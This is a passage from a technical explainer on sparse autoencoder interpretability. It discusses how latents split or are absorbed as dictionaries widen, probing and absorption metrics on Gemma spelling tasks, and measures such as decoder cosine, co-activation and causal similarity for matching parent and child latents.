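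Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries widened, from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with about a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often latents fired, and they found the same trend in seven kinds of autoencoder. The narrowing of latents does not by itself explain the decline, because the new passages imitate each latent's own examples. For example, a child latent that fired on every hyphen after "multi" and nowhere else should score close to 1.

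A latent may miss passages because its siblings fire on them instead, as they did for the Arabic-script latent. Checking whether the siblings fire on those passages would test this.

The researchers excluded latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 51% of the latents in the narrowest dictionaries and 79% in the widest, so the averages cover a smaller share of the latents in wider dictionaries. They also excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, which could rule out many child latents.

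*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* casts doubt on whether width is the main cause. The study varied width and $K$ separately in autoencoders for GPT-2, and measured how often rarely firing latents still fired after the text was paraphrased. Average sensitivity was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 at the three widths, but fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as $K$ rose from 32 to 128. In the earlier study, by contrast, sensitivity was higher when L0, the number of active latents, was higher.

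The two studies tested different latents, models and kinds of text, so both results may be right. The paraphrase study also averaged the activations of all tokens in a text and encoded the average, whereas autoencoders normally encode one token at a time. Either way, the results are another reason to compare a parent and its children in dictionaries with similar L0.

Written prompts also tend to be shorter than ordinary text. In about 30% of the passages in the generated-text study, at most five tokens came before the one that should have activated the latent, and failures were more common when little text came before it. Eight latents had clear explanations but a sensitivity of zero, and for three of them the passages' abrupt openings may have been the cause. The hyphen in "A 3-point landing" also comes very early, so a latent might not activate there for reasons unrelated to the "3". Adding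 the same ordinary sentence before every prompt would reduce this problem.

### Matched controls with an intervention

None of these tests shows that a latent affects the model's output, but a researcher can add an intervention to a set of contrast prompts. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for subject–verb agreement. They combined ten sentence templates with 40 subjects and 20 other nouns, each in the singular and plural, which gives

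$$10\times40\times20\times2\times2=32{,}000$$

prompts. A prompt of this kind might begin "The key near the cabinet". Changing "key" to "keys" means that the next word should be "are" instead of "is". Changing "cabinet" to "cabinets" is a matched control, because it alters the number of a noun but not the correct verb. Delisle and Tan kept only examples with the same number of tokens and with corresponding words in the same positions. They also used different templates and words for choosing latents and for testing them.

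They then copied the activations of five latents from one prompt into another. They had chosen the five from the 50 latents whose ablation most harmed the model's predictions. A trial succeeded only if the model switched between "is" and "are" when the activations came from a prompt with a changed subject, and kept its original preference when they came from the control. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, these latents passed the control every time but never changed the verb, so the success rate was zero. A latent that has no effect will always pass a control, just as one that never fires will pass every sibling prompt.

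Many of the 50 helped reconstruct a single direction that dominates the activations in these models. When Delisle and Tan excluded latents aligned with that direction, the success rate rose to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, where the direction is less dominant, the success rate was about 65% whether or not they excluded those latents.

A similar test for the hyphen child would copy its activation from "She bought a multi-" into "She bought a long-". If the child affects the output as its boosted tokens suggest, words that fit after "multi-" should become more likely. As a control, copying the activation from "He sold a multi-" into "She bought a multi-" should change the predictions very little.

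## Tests on tokens whose correct label is known

Bricken and colleagues could measure how often their Arabic-script latent missed Arabic because Unicode specifies which characters are Arabic. Whether a token made of English letters starts with S is also clear-cut, so a researcher can label the whole vocabulary and count both a latent's false positives and its misses. Chanin and colleagues used first letters to study what happens to general latents. Some had split into narrower latents in an orderly way. Others seemed to keep their general meaning but failed to fire on scattered words, a failure called feature absorption.

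### The spelling task

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Each prompt contained solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ended with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The researchers recorded the model's activations at the token "dog".

They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier that multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds the results, and predicts that the token starts with that letter if the total is high enough. The weights form a direction, written $p$ below. The probe helps to explain a latent's misses. If both the probe and the S latent fail on a token, the model may represent that token's first letter only weakly. If the probe succeeds but the latent doesn't fire, the latent missed information that was in the activations.

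To combine specificity and sensitivity, the researchers used the F1 score:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{specificity}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A latent with 90% specificity and 45% sensitivity has an F1 of 0.60, which is closer to the lower figure. The best single latents did not match the probes in any of the dictionaries.

### K-sparse probing

If a letter has split, two or three latents together should identify it much better than one. K-sparse probing measures this:

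1. Train a classifier on the activations of all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
2. Keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights.
3. Train a new classifier that uses only those $k$ latents.
4. Calculate its F1 on tokens held back from training.
5. Repeat with a larger $k$. Chanin and colleagues went from 1 to 15.

They count a split when adding one latent raises F1 by more than 0.03. They chose this value after looking at typical cases, and report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 works well.

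The letter L shows a clear split in a layer 0 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no added latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. The two L latents divide the letter by case. Latent 7112 fires on lowercase tokens, even the "la" inside "naplaćuje", and latent 7657 fires on capitals, as in "LIFT" and "Louise".

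A rise of 0.08 in F1 suggests that the two latents divide the L tokens unevenly. Suppose neither latent ever fires on the wrong letter, they never fire on the same token, and together they catch every L. If one latent covers a share $s$ of the L tokens, its F1 alone is $2s/(1+s)$. The pair's F1 is 1, so a rise of 0.08 means that $s$ is about 85%, leaving 15% for the other latent. The real latents don't meet these assumptions exactly, so their shares may differ.

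### What a rise in F1 can't show

By the same calculation, with a threshold of 0.03, a perfect latent that completes the set must cover about 6% of the tokens to count as a child. The rule can also miss a feature that has split into many small pieces. If 100 latents each covered 1% of a feature's tokens, the best one would have an F1 of 0.020 and the best two 0.039, a rise too small to count as a split. This could matter for families like the hundred or more latents for "the" in *Towards Monosemanticity*.

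The rule also requires labels, which few features have, and it uses only one dictionary, so it can't identify a parent latent. A researcher could adapt the method by using a parent's activations as the labels. In the hyphen experiment, that would mean finding how many latents in the wider dictionary are needed to predict where latent 240's activation exceeds 2, without defining a counting word.

A human label may also combine things that the model represents separately. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, suggests that a model might represent "is the letter L" as "is a capital L or a lowercase l". The dictionary would then have recovered two real features, which would look like one split feature only because the label combines them. F1 can't distinguish this case from splitting because it depends only on when latents fire.

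Chanin and colleagues set the latent for a word's true first letter to zero and raised the latent for another letter to its usual level. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, the model often switched to the new letter, though some tokens changed completely and others not at all. This is evidence that the model uses letter latents. One could test the division by case by exchanging the activations of the two L latents and checking whether the model starts treating a lowercase word as capitalised.

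Small rises in F1 also need some caution. Chanin ran a standard sparse-probing test five times on one Gemma Scope dictionary, changing only the random seed. Two single runs with $k=1$ had to differ by about 0.035 in accuracy before the difference was reliable. That test used other concepts, such as professions, and compared separate runs, whereas the split rule compares values of $k$ within a run. Still, if F1 rises by barely more than 0.03, it is worth repeating the test with other seeds.

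### The latent that skips "short"

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a detector for tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can output its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

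Latent 1085 might represent only the word's meaning, with the letter represented elsewhere. To check, Chanin and colleagues compared its decoder direction with the probe direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.12. This was about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but latent 1085 was about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other S words, so the two contribute about the same amount along the probe direction. For example, if latent 6510 has a cosine of 0.6 and an activation of 10, it contributes 6 units, as does latent 1085 with a cosine of 0.12 and an activation of 50.

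Two ablations tested whether the model uses this contribution. The researchers measured the model's preference for the correct letter as its logit minus the average logit of the other 25:

$$m=g_y-\frac{1}{25}\sum_{l\ne y}g_l$$

Ablating latent 1085 at "short" lowered $m$ by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. The effect disappeared when the part of latent 1085's direction along $p$ was removed before ablation. So the model's answer depended on the small S component of the "short" latent rather than on the rest of it. This is strong evidence, but only for one word in one dictionary.

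### Why training favours absorption

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data whose true features they knew. Each activation was the sum of whichever of four perpendicular features were present. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature a child of another, so that it occurred only when its parent did, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". The parent's latent now fired only when the child was absent, and the decoder direction of the child's latent became the sum of both features.

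Let $f_1$ be the parent feature and $f_2$ the child, and let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder and decoder directions are

$$e_1=f_1-\delta f_2,\qquad e_2=f_2$$

$$d_1=f_1,\qquad d_2=f_2+\delta f_1$$

When both features are present, the parent's latent has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the child's has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1+(f_2+\delta f_1)=f_1+f_2$$

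which is exact for every $\delta$. But the average sum of the activations is

$$p_{11}(2-\delta)+p_{10}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the parent is. In the artificial data the parent was present 25% of the time and the child 5%, so $p_{11}$ is 0.05 and $p_{10}$ is 0.20. The sum falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption, and the reconstruction is no worse. A sparsity penalty therefore rewards absorption.

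This derivation doesn't constrain decoder directions to length one. With that constraint, the child's activation rises to $\sqrt2$ and the sum with full absorption is about 0.27, so absorption still lowers the sum. Shi and colleagues point out that the proof covers only this family of solutions, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary has absorption.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature varied in strength, its latent fired alongside the child's, but only at 0.22 instead of 1. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67. The researchers also found absorption in an autoencoder that limits the number of active latents instead of penalising the sum of their activations.

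### The absorption rate

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues first use k-sparse probing to find all the main latents for a letter, so that a clean split doesn't count as absorption. They then collect the tokens on which none of these latents fires but the probe is correct, taking a random 200 if there are more. At each of these tokens they estimate the effect of ablating every latent. The token counts as absorbed if the latent whose ablation most reduces $m$ meets two conditions:

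- Its cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025.
- Its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate}=\frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

If the probe is right about 900 S tokens, if the main latents miss 120 of them, and if 90 of those 120 meet both conditions, the rate is 90/900, or 10%.

Average absorption rates across letters reached about 0.35 in some dictionaries, and were higher in wider dictionaries and those with a lower L0. The measure can undercount absorption because it ignores partial absorption and absorption spread across several latents. But Shi and colleagues note that no one has estimated how many false positives it produces. It also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, attention has already moved the information about the letter to the end of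 the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect on the answer.

The absorption rate depends on the 0.03 rule, which determines which latents count as main ones. The boundary between a split and absorption therefore depends partly on how many tokens a latent covers. A latent for capital L that covers 15% of the tokens is part of a split, but one that covers 2% could only count as an absorber, even if its firing pattern were equally sensible.

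### Telling a clean split from absorption

The three usual checks differ in how well they separate the two L latents from the pair involved in "short".

| Check | Clean split: 7112 and 7657 | Absorption: 6510 and 1085 | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating contexts | lowercase l; capital L | many S words; forms of "short" | No, because the gap in 6510 doesn't appear |
| Boosted logits | probably tokens related to L | probably tokens related to S; tokens related to "short" | Unlikely from the top of the list |
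| Contrast prompts | case decides which latent fires | 6510 fires on other S words but not on "short" | Yes, if the prompts include a skipped word |

Top-activating contexts are misleading here because the lists for both latents in the absorbing pair look right. A reader would conclude that the dictionary has a general S latent and a separate latent for "short", and would not see that the general latent fails to fire on some tokens where the "short" latent does.

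Boosted logits are little better. Only a small part of latent 1085's direction points towards S, so tokens related to "short" would probably fill the top of its list of boosted tokens. These latents are also in the first few layers, where boosted tokens often just resemble the tokens that activate the latent. The ablation was informative because the task was to give the first letter, so the model had to use it.

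Contrast prompts can expose the gap only if they include enough different words. If a latent skips 5% of S tokens, ten randomly chosen S words have a 60% chance of including none of the skipped ones. A 95% chance of including at least one takes 59 words. When the labels are known, the researcher can easily run every S token in the vocabulary. The test prompts for the hyphen after counting words included only four positive words, so they could easily have missed a gap at, say, "quadruple-".

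A failed prompt shows only that the latent missed a case. To establish absorption, the researcher also has to find another latent that fires in its place and contributes the missing direction. To establish a clean split, the researcher has to find a rule, such as letter case, that predicts which latent fires on untested words.

### Later versions of the metric

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, replaced the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer. For the latents that might be absorbing the letter, it asks what share of the activation's component along the probe direction they supply:

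$$\text{share}=\frac{\sum_i a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{x\cdot p}$$

Here $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $x$ is the model's activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that the default settings require a share of at least 0.4 and a cosine similarity of at least 0.025. They also keep the 0.03 rule for splits. If $x\cdot p$ were 10 at "short", the contribution of 6 in the example above would be a share of 0.6 and would count as absorption.

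This version can detect partial absorption and several latents absorbing together. Unlike the ablation, it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbing latent's contribution. Its results also depend on how well the model spells. Karvonen and colleagues found different patterns in the much smaller Pythia-160M, and they attribute the difference to weaker representations of concepts such as spelling. In Gemma 2 2B, absorption increased with dictionary width in every design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of several widths together.

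SAEBench also measures splitting, and treats it as a fault even when the pieces make sense. *Feature Hedging* (2025) explains that a dictionary should still be able to represent the general concept. A dictionary that cleanly splits L into uppercase and lowercase latents therefore scores worse than one that keeps a single L latent. Someone who wants narrower latents would prefer the dictionary with the worse score.

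Recent studies have added minimum F1 scores. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) averages only over letters for which the probe's F1 is above 0.6, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, require an F1 above 0.4 before they count a latent as representing a letter. A latent that never fires on the wrong letter reaches 0.4 when it covers a quarter of that letter's tokens, so if each child must pass alone, a letter can have at most three such children that don't overlap. The rule keeps out poor matches, but it also excludes small children like latent 7657 if it really covers only about 15% of L tokens.

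### Absorption in 2026

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the fullest recent results, from 36 dictionaries for a Gemma model. In one dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the latent for tokens starting with S had a specificity of 0.76 and a sensitivity of 0.77. It missed 682 S tokens, and other latents absorbed 486 of those, or about 16% of all the S tokens tested. One latent absorbed 306. It fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "stasis", "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of the tokens that activate it start with S.

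So this absorbing latent's property only partly overlaps with "starts with S", unlike "short", which is a child of it. Where both properties are present, the dictionary uses the more specific latent. This pattern seems to be common. None of the 7,067 absorbing latents in the study fired mainly within the range of the letter latent it replaced. That is partly automatic, since the letter latent doesn't fire when absorption occurs. Stronger evidence is that, in the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated absorbing latents didn't start with the letter. The artificial data, in which a child almost never occurs without its parent, therefore explains why absorption is advantageous but doesn't describe many real cases.

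Absorption accounted for only 19% of the tokens that the letter latents missed across all 36 dictionaries, although it accounted for 50% to 71% in the wider Top-K dictionaries with an L0 of at most 80. Some of the other misses were Indonesian verbs. The latent for B missed 84 verbs starting with "ber-" that the probe got right, and only one of these was absorbed. The model represents the first letter of these verbs weakly, so the latent's failure to fire on them is little evidence about splitting. Sensitivity is therefore a poor substitute for the absorption rate, and the correlation between the two across dictionaries was only 0.15.

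The study also casts doubt on whether the labels match what the latents detect. Of 936 combinations of a dictionary and a letter, only 5% had a latent that closely matched the letter. More often, the best latent covered nearly all the tokens starting with the letter but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with it. The extra tokens tended to have the letter near the start, such as "getBean" and "listBox" for B, so the model seems to represent roughly whether the letter is near the start. Some of a latent's apparent errors may therefore come from this mismatch, even though spelling gives every token a correct label.

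Rates from different papers may not even measure the same thing. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a dictionary that represents a family of concepts by its parent direction alone, with no separate children. By the usual definition, that is a feature that hasn't split. They model each child as the parent direction plus a part of its own with length $\alpha$. When $k$ children are present together, representing each one costs $\lambda k$ in sparsity, while using only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2k$. The parent alone is cheaper when

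$$\lambda\ge\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

If the children never occur together, as with capital and lowercase L, no value of $\lambda$ satisfies this condition. Separate children are then always better than the parent alone, provided the dictionary has room for them.

### Using the child's own activations as labels

Few features have labels as clear as a token's first letter, but a researcher can use a latent's activations as labels for a probe. Cao and colleagues did this to test whether two latents are parent and child. They started with what they call activation coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent also fires. The coverage of a split is instead calculated over the parent's activations.

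Activation coverage can be perfect for unrelated latents. One latent in the study fired on words about time, such as "weekdays" and "morning". Its supposed children included a latent for political words, such as "Republican" and "Democrat", but the time latent fired only weakly on those words. Another latent fired on 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, so it seemed to be the parent of almost everything.

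The researchers therefore trained a probe to detect when the child fires, and used the probe's direction to represent the child's concept. A parent-child pair passes if both latents' decoder directions are among the five in the dictionary that best match the probe's direction. The time latent failed as a parent of the political latent but passed as a parent of two latents with narrower time-related meanings. By this test, Tree SAE, a design in which a child can fire only when its assigned parent does, contained many more genuine pairs than the alternatives. This is partly because its training encourages the alignment that the test measures.

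Identifying a parent latent requires activation coverage as well as matching directions. For a child that fires on "Monday", the time latent was only the third-best match. A latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" came second because it fires on similar tokens, but it represents a different concept, so it isn't a plausible parent.

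## When measures of similarity disagree about parent and child

Researchers can compare the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction, the tokens on which they fire, or their effects on the model's output to decide whether one is the parent of the other. Cao and colleagues combined directions with activations because activations alone matched some latents to implausible parents. These measures often disagree, which makes them harder to combine. Some disagreements reveal a bad match, but even a perfect split would produce others.

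### What each measure compares

Suvorikova and colleagues give a formula for each comparison. Write $h_j$ for the activation of latent $j$, $d_j$ for its decoder direction (scaled to length one), and $E$ for an average over tokens. Decoder cosine is

$$s_{\text{dec}}=d_j\cdot d_k$$

Co-activation similarity is

$$\rho=\frac{E[h_jh_k]}{\sqrt{E[h_j^2]\,E[h_k^2]}}$$

The quantity $E[h_j^2]$, a latent's average squared activation, is called its energy. For causal similarity, let $F$ be the part of the model that turns the activations $x$ into logits. Ablating latent $j$ changes the logits by

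$$e_j=F(x-h_jd_j)-F(x)$$

and causal similarity compares these changes for two latents:

$$s_{\text{caus}}=\frac{E[e_j\cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{E\|e_j\|^2\,E\|e_k\|^2}}$$

Each measure resembles a check that researchers already make by eye.

| Measure | Range | Closest informal check |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | −1 to 1 | Comparing two lists of boosted logits |
| Co-activation similarity | 0 to 1 | Comparing top-activating contexts, or running the same contrast prompts on both latents |
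| Causal similarity | −1 to 1 | Ablating each latent in the same text and comparing the changes |

### Same direction, different tokens

Decoder cosine and co-activation similarity can take opposite extremes, even in a dictionary that reconstructs the activations perfectly. Suvorikova and colleagues prove this with two constructions. In one, the activations always point in a single direction but vary in strength. One latent fires when the strength is at most 2, another fires when it is greater, and both add the same direction. In the other, two perpendicular directions always occur together at equal strength, and each has its own latent. With strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four tokens, the activations are as follows:

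| Construction | Latent J | Latent K | Decoder cosine | Co-activation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One direction, divided by strength | 1, 2, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Two perpendicular directions | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 |

The proof establishes that both constructions are possible, but not how common they are. Training discourages the second, because a single latent pointing midway between the two directions would give the same reconstruction with half as many active latents. The first is a small example of a clean split. Sibling latents should have similar directions and rarely fire together, so a high decoder cosine with a co-activation similarity near zero is a good sign that two latents are siblings, but would be a reason to reject a parent-child match.

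### How causal similarity combines the two

Causal similarity is easiest to understand when the rest of the model is linear. A fixed matrix $J$, called the Jacobian, then converts any change in the activations into a change in the logits. In that case,

$$s_{\text{caus}}=\rho\times\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k)$$

Two latents' causal similarity is their co-activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their directions after the model has transformed those directions into effects on the logits. For example, a co-activation similarity of 0.8 and a cosine of 0.5 give a causal similarity of 0.4.

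Causal similarity can therefore never be larger in magnitude than co-activation similarity. Siblings that never fire together have a causal similarity of zero, even if they boost exactly the same tokens, so a researcher who wants to compare what siblings do when they fire should use the transformed cosine alone. In a one-layer model, this is roughly the cosine between their logit weights.

The transformation can also change the angle between two directions completely. Suppose two decoder directions share a large component $u$ and differ in a small one, $v$:

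$$d_j=\frac{u+0.1v}{\sqrt{1.01}},\qquad d_k=\frac{u-0.1v}{\sqrt{1.01}}$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the decoder cosine of the two latents is 0.98. If $u$ has no effect on the logits, only $v$ matters, and the latents push the logits in opposite directions, so their transformed cosine is −1. Two perpendicular decoder directions can also have identical effects on the logits, which gives a decoder cosine of 0 and a transformed cosine of 1.

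A direction with no effect is a realistic possibility, because the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied discards at least 384 of the 512 dimensions of its neurons' activity. Two latents trained on those neurons could have a high decoder cosine mainly because they agree in the discarded dimensions.

In a deeper model, the Jacobian changes from token to token, and the formula is only an approximation for small activations that can fail badly. For example, in a model with one activation, $z$, and the output $z+Kz^3$, the slope at zero is 1 whatever the value of $K$, but removing a contribution of 1 from an activation of zero changes the output by $1+K$. For latents with large activations, it is therefore safer to measure the effects by ablation than to infer them from directions.

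### Matching activations, unrelated logit weights

Bricken and colleagues found large disagreements between measures when they compared latents from two one-layer models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. A decoder direction from one model has no meaning in the other's neurons, so they compared activations on about 41 million tokens and logit weights over the shared vocabulary. They used ordinary correlation, which subtracts each latent's average first. For latents that seldom fire, the result is close to co-activation similarity.

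The most striking pair of latents fires on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392". Their activations have a correlation of 0.98, but their logit weights are negatively correlated, even though both latents predict the full stop that follows "pone". The Arabic-script latent and its counterpart in the other model have correlations of 0.91 for activations and 0.23 for logit weights, although both strongly boost Arabic characters.

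The low figures come from interference weights, the small weights that a latent has for tokens unrelated to its purpose. The two models have different interference weights, and a correlation over the whole vocabulary counts every token equally.

Suppose that, in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, two latents each give the full stop a weight of 3, and their other weights are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between them has an expected value of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.0045, so it would be negative about a third of the time even though both latents predict the full stop. If they shared 150 such tokens instead of one, the expected correlation would be about 0.23, like that of the Arabic latents.

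Most interference weights hardly matter in practice, because the model has already made those tokens very unlikely by other means. To reflect this, Bricken and colleagues multiplied a latent's activation at each token by its logit weight for the token that actually came next:

$$\text{attribution}=h_j(t)\times w_{j,\,\text{next}(t)}$$

If both latents fire at 5 on "pone" and their weights for the full stop are 3.0 and 2.8, multiplying activation by weight gives attributions of 15 and 14. The comparison then excludes the thousands of noisy weights for tokens that never follow "pone". Measured this way, pairs with similar activations usually had similar effects.

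Some of that agreement is automatic because attribution is zero wherever a latent doesn't fire. Two latents that fire on the same rare tokens will therefore agree on nearly all the others. For a suspected parent and child, a stricter test would compare attributions only on tokens where both fire. If the child predicts something more specific than the parent, the difference should appear on those tokens.

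### What a perfect split scores

In the ideal split described at the start, each child copies the parent's activation on its own share of the inputs and is silent elsewhere. The decoder cosine between the parent and every child is then 1. Co-activation similarity is lower. If the parent's energy is $m$ and child $i$ has energy $m_i$, the average product of their activations is also $m_i$, so

$$\rho=\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m\,m_i}}=\sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

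Three children that divide the parent's energy into 50%, 30% and 20% have these scores:

| Child's share of the parent's energy | Decoder cosine with parent | Co-activation similarity with parent | Causal similarity with parent (constant Jacobian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The score of 0.45 doesn't mean anything is wrong with the child, because scores fall as the number of children grows, even in a perfect split. If a feature split perfectly into equal children, each would score 0.32 with ten children and 0.10 with a hundred. A cutoff of 0.5 would reject all of these children, though it might seem lenient.

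Each share is a fraction of the parent's energy rather than of its tokens. If a child fires on a fifth of the parent's tokens, and activation on those tokens is twice as high as on the rest, the child has half the energy and scores 0.71.

Squaring the scores recovers the shares, and in this example the squares add up to 1. But they can also add up to 1 when the children don't cover the whole parent. Suppose the child with 50% of the energy covers one half of the parent's range, and the other two children divide that same half between them. The three children's scores with the parent are still 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45, but together they cover only half of the parent's energy. Comparing the children with one another reveals the overlap. The largest child has a co-activation similarity of 0.77 with one sibling and 0.63 with the other, whereas in a perfect split all the siblings would score 0 with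 one another.

The children therefore have to be judged as a set. Zhang and colleagues, whose Gemma dictionaries supplied the recent absorption results, define a feature as split when its children together activate on approximately the same inputs as the parent and hardly overlap with each other. They point out that sparsity favours small overlaps, because inputs in an overlap activate several latents at once.

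A researcher can also sum the children's activations at each token and compute the co-activation similarity between that total and the parent's activation. The similarity is 1 for the perfect split. It is 0.71 for the overlapping set, because the total is zero on tokens that account for half of the parent's energy.

Co-activation similarities that perfectly match a clean split can also come from feature absorption. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model of absorption, a general latent that loses 20% of its energy has similarities of 0.89 with what remains of it and 0.45 with the absorbing latent. A clean split into shares of 80% and 20% gives the same two numbers. Comparing directions can help distinguish the two cases, because the absorbing latent also adds the direction of a more specific feature.

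### Dividing a latent's energy among its matches

Pairwise scores also allow one latent to be the best match for many others, with no limit on how much of it they share. Suvorikova and colleagues address this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for finding the cheapest way to move goods between two sets of places. Here the goods are energy. Each dictionary's total energy is set to 1, each latent in one dictionary supplies its share, and each latent in the other receives its share. Moving energy from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

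$$c_{jk}=2(1-\rho_{jk})$$

per unit, so moving it to a latent that never fires on the same tokens costs the maximum of 2. The method minimises the total cost, together with a term that favours spreading each latent's energy over several matches.

A transported fraction is the share of one latent's energy that goes to another. In the perfect split, the parent sends 50%, 30% and 20% of its energy to the three children, and each child receives all its energy from the parent. These fractions describe the relationship better than similarity scores of 0.71, 0.55 and 0.45. They also differ by direction, which helps show which latent is broader.

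Suvorikova and colleagues report such an asymmetry between two latents from dictionaries for a small model trained on children's stories. Both latents have "mom", "dad" and "my" among their top tokens. On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's energy went to the second, but this was only 54.76% of the energy the second received. The second latent's share of its dictionary's energy must therefore be about 1.8 times the first's.

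The first latent looks like a child of the second, even though both dictionaries have 64 latents and differ only in their random seeds. An asymmetry of this kind is therefore not enough to show that widening a dictionary caused a split.

Another weakness of transported fractions is that a latent with no real counterpart still sends out 100% of its energy, though at a high transport cost. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore also calculate how much energy goes to matches below a chosen cost. This cutoff needs care. In the perfect split, the cost for the 20% child is 1.11, so a cutoff of 1, halfway along the scale, would exclude it.

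The fractions also depend on the other latents in the two dictionaries, which compete for the same energy. The fractions are exactly 50%, 30% and 20% when the calculation includes only the parent and its children. Adding thousands of other latents can change them, as can strengthening the term that spreads energy out.

### How researchers match parents with children

Researchers usually use simpler methods. Bricken and colleagues used masked cosine similarity, which compares two latents' activations only on tokens where one chosen latent fires. They calculated it with each latent as the chosen one and kept the higher value. In the perfect split, the parent and child activate equally wherever the child fires, so every child scores 1, however small its share.

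Masked similarity solves the problem with narrow child latents but creates another. A latent that fires on every token at a steady strength would score close to 1 with any narrow latent whose activation is also steady, so it would look like the parent of much of the dictionary. This happened in Cao and colleagues' study with a latent that fired on 20% of all tokens. Masked similarity can identify a latent whose activations fall within another's, but it doesn't show that the two have related meanings.

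Bricken and colleagues connected two latents when their masked similarity exceeded about 0.4, a value they chose only to keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing a good deal of splitting. They started from three latents for technical writing in the dictionary of 512 and followed the connections into wider dictionaries, where some latents distinguished "the" from "a". Some of the finer latents in the graph were connected to more than one broader latent. A child with two parents will fire outside the range of each, which lowers its scores with both. The researchers also found children by manual inspection, which is how they identified a family of latents for the token "P".

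### Stitching dictionaries together

Decoder cosine takes much less computation because it requires no text. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, used it to compare GPT-2 dictionaries with widths from 768 to 98,304. They counted a latent in the wider dictionary as a child if its decoder cosine with any latent in the narrower one exceeded 0.7. They called the wider dictionary's remaining latents novel.

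The researchers then tested the threshold by adding latents from the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary, one at a time. A latent that brings new information should reduce the reconstruction error, while one that duplicates an existing latent should increase it, because the dictionary then adds the same direction twice.

| Latents in the wider dictionary | Number | Reduced the error | Increased the error |
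|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine of at most 0.7) | 657 | 628 (96%) | 29 (4%) |
| Children (cosine above 0.7) | 879 | 281 (32%) | 598 (68%) |

One of the novel latents fired on "make sure". Its closest match in the narrower dictionary was a latent for words like "suggest" and "note", with a cosine similarity of 0.35. By contrast, two latents that fired on "with" had a cosine similarity of 0.99.

The test supports the label "novel" much better than the label "child". Nearly a third of the latents labeled "child" added something that the narrower dictionary lacked. Bussmann and Leask describe both the measure and the threshold as somewhat arbitrary. They also report that decoder cosine and masked similarity are highly correlated for similar latents, but this doesn't help when one measure is high and the other is low.

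A fixed threshold for decoder cosine can also reject genuine children. Bussmann and Leask found a weekday latent in the dictionary of 768 and latents for individual days in the dictionary of 49,152. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days. If $k$ children all have a cosine of $c$ with one another, the cosine between each child and their average is

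$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)c}{k}}$$

If seven day features have a cosine of 0.4 between each pair, each has a cosine of 0.697 with the parent. All seven would narrowly miss the threshold and count as novel, even though the parent is exactly their average. Children's cosines with the parent fall as the number of children grows and as the children differ more from each other.

### When the nearest match is not a parent

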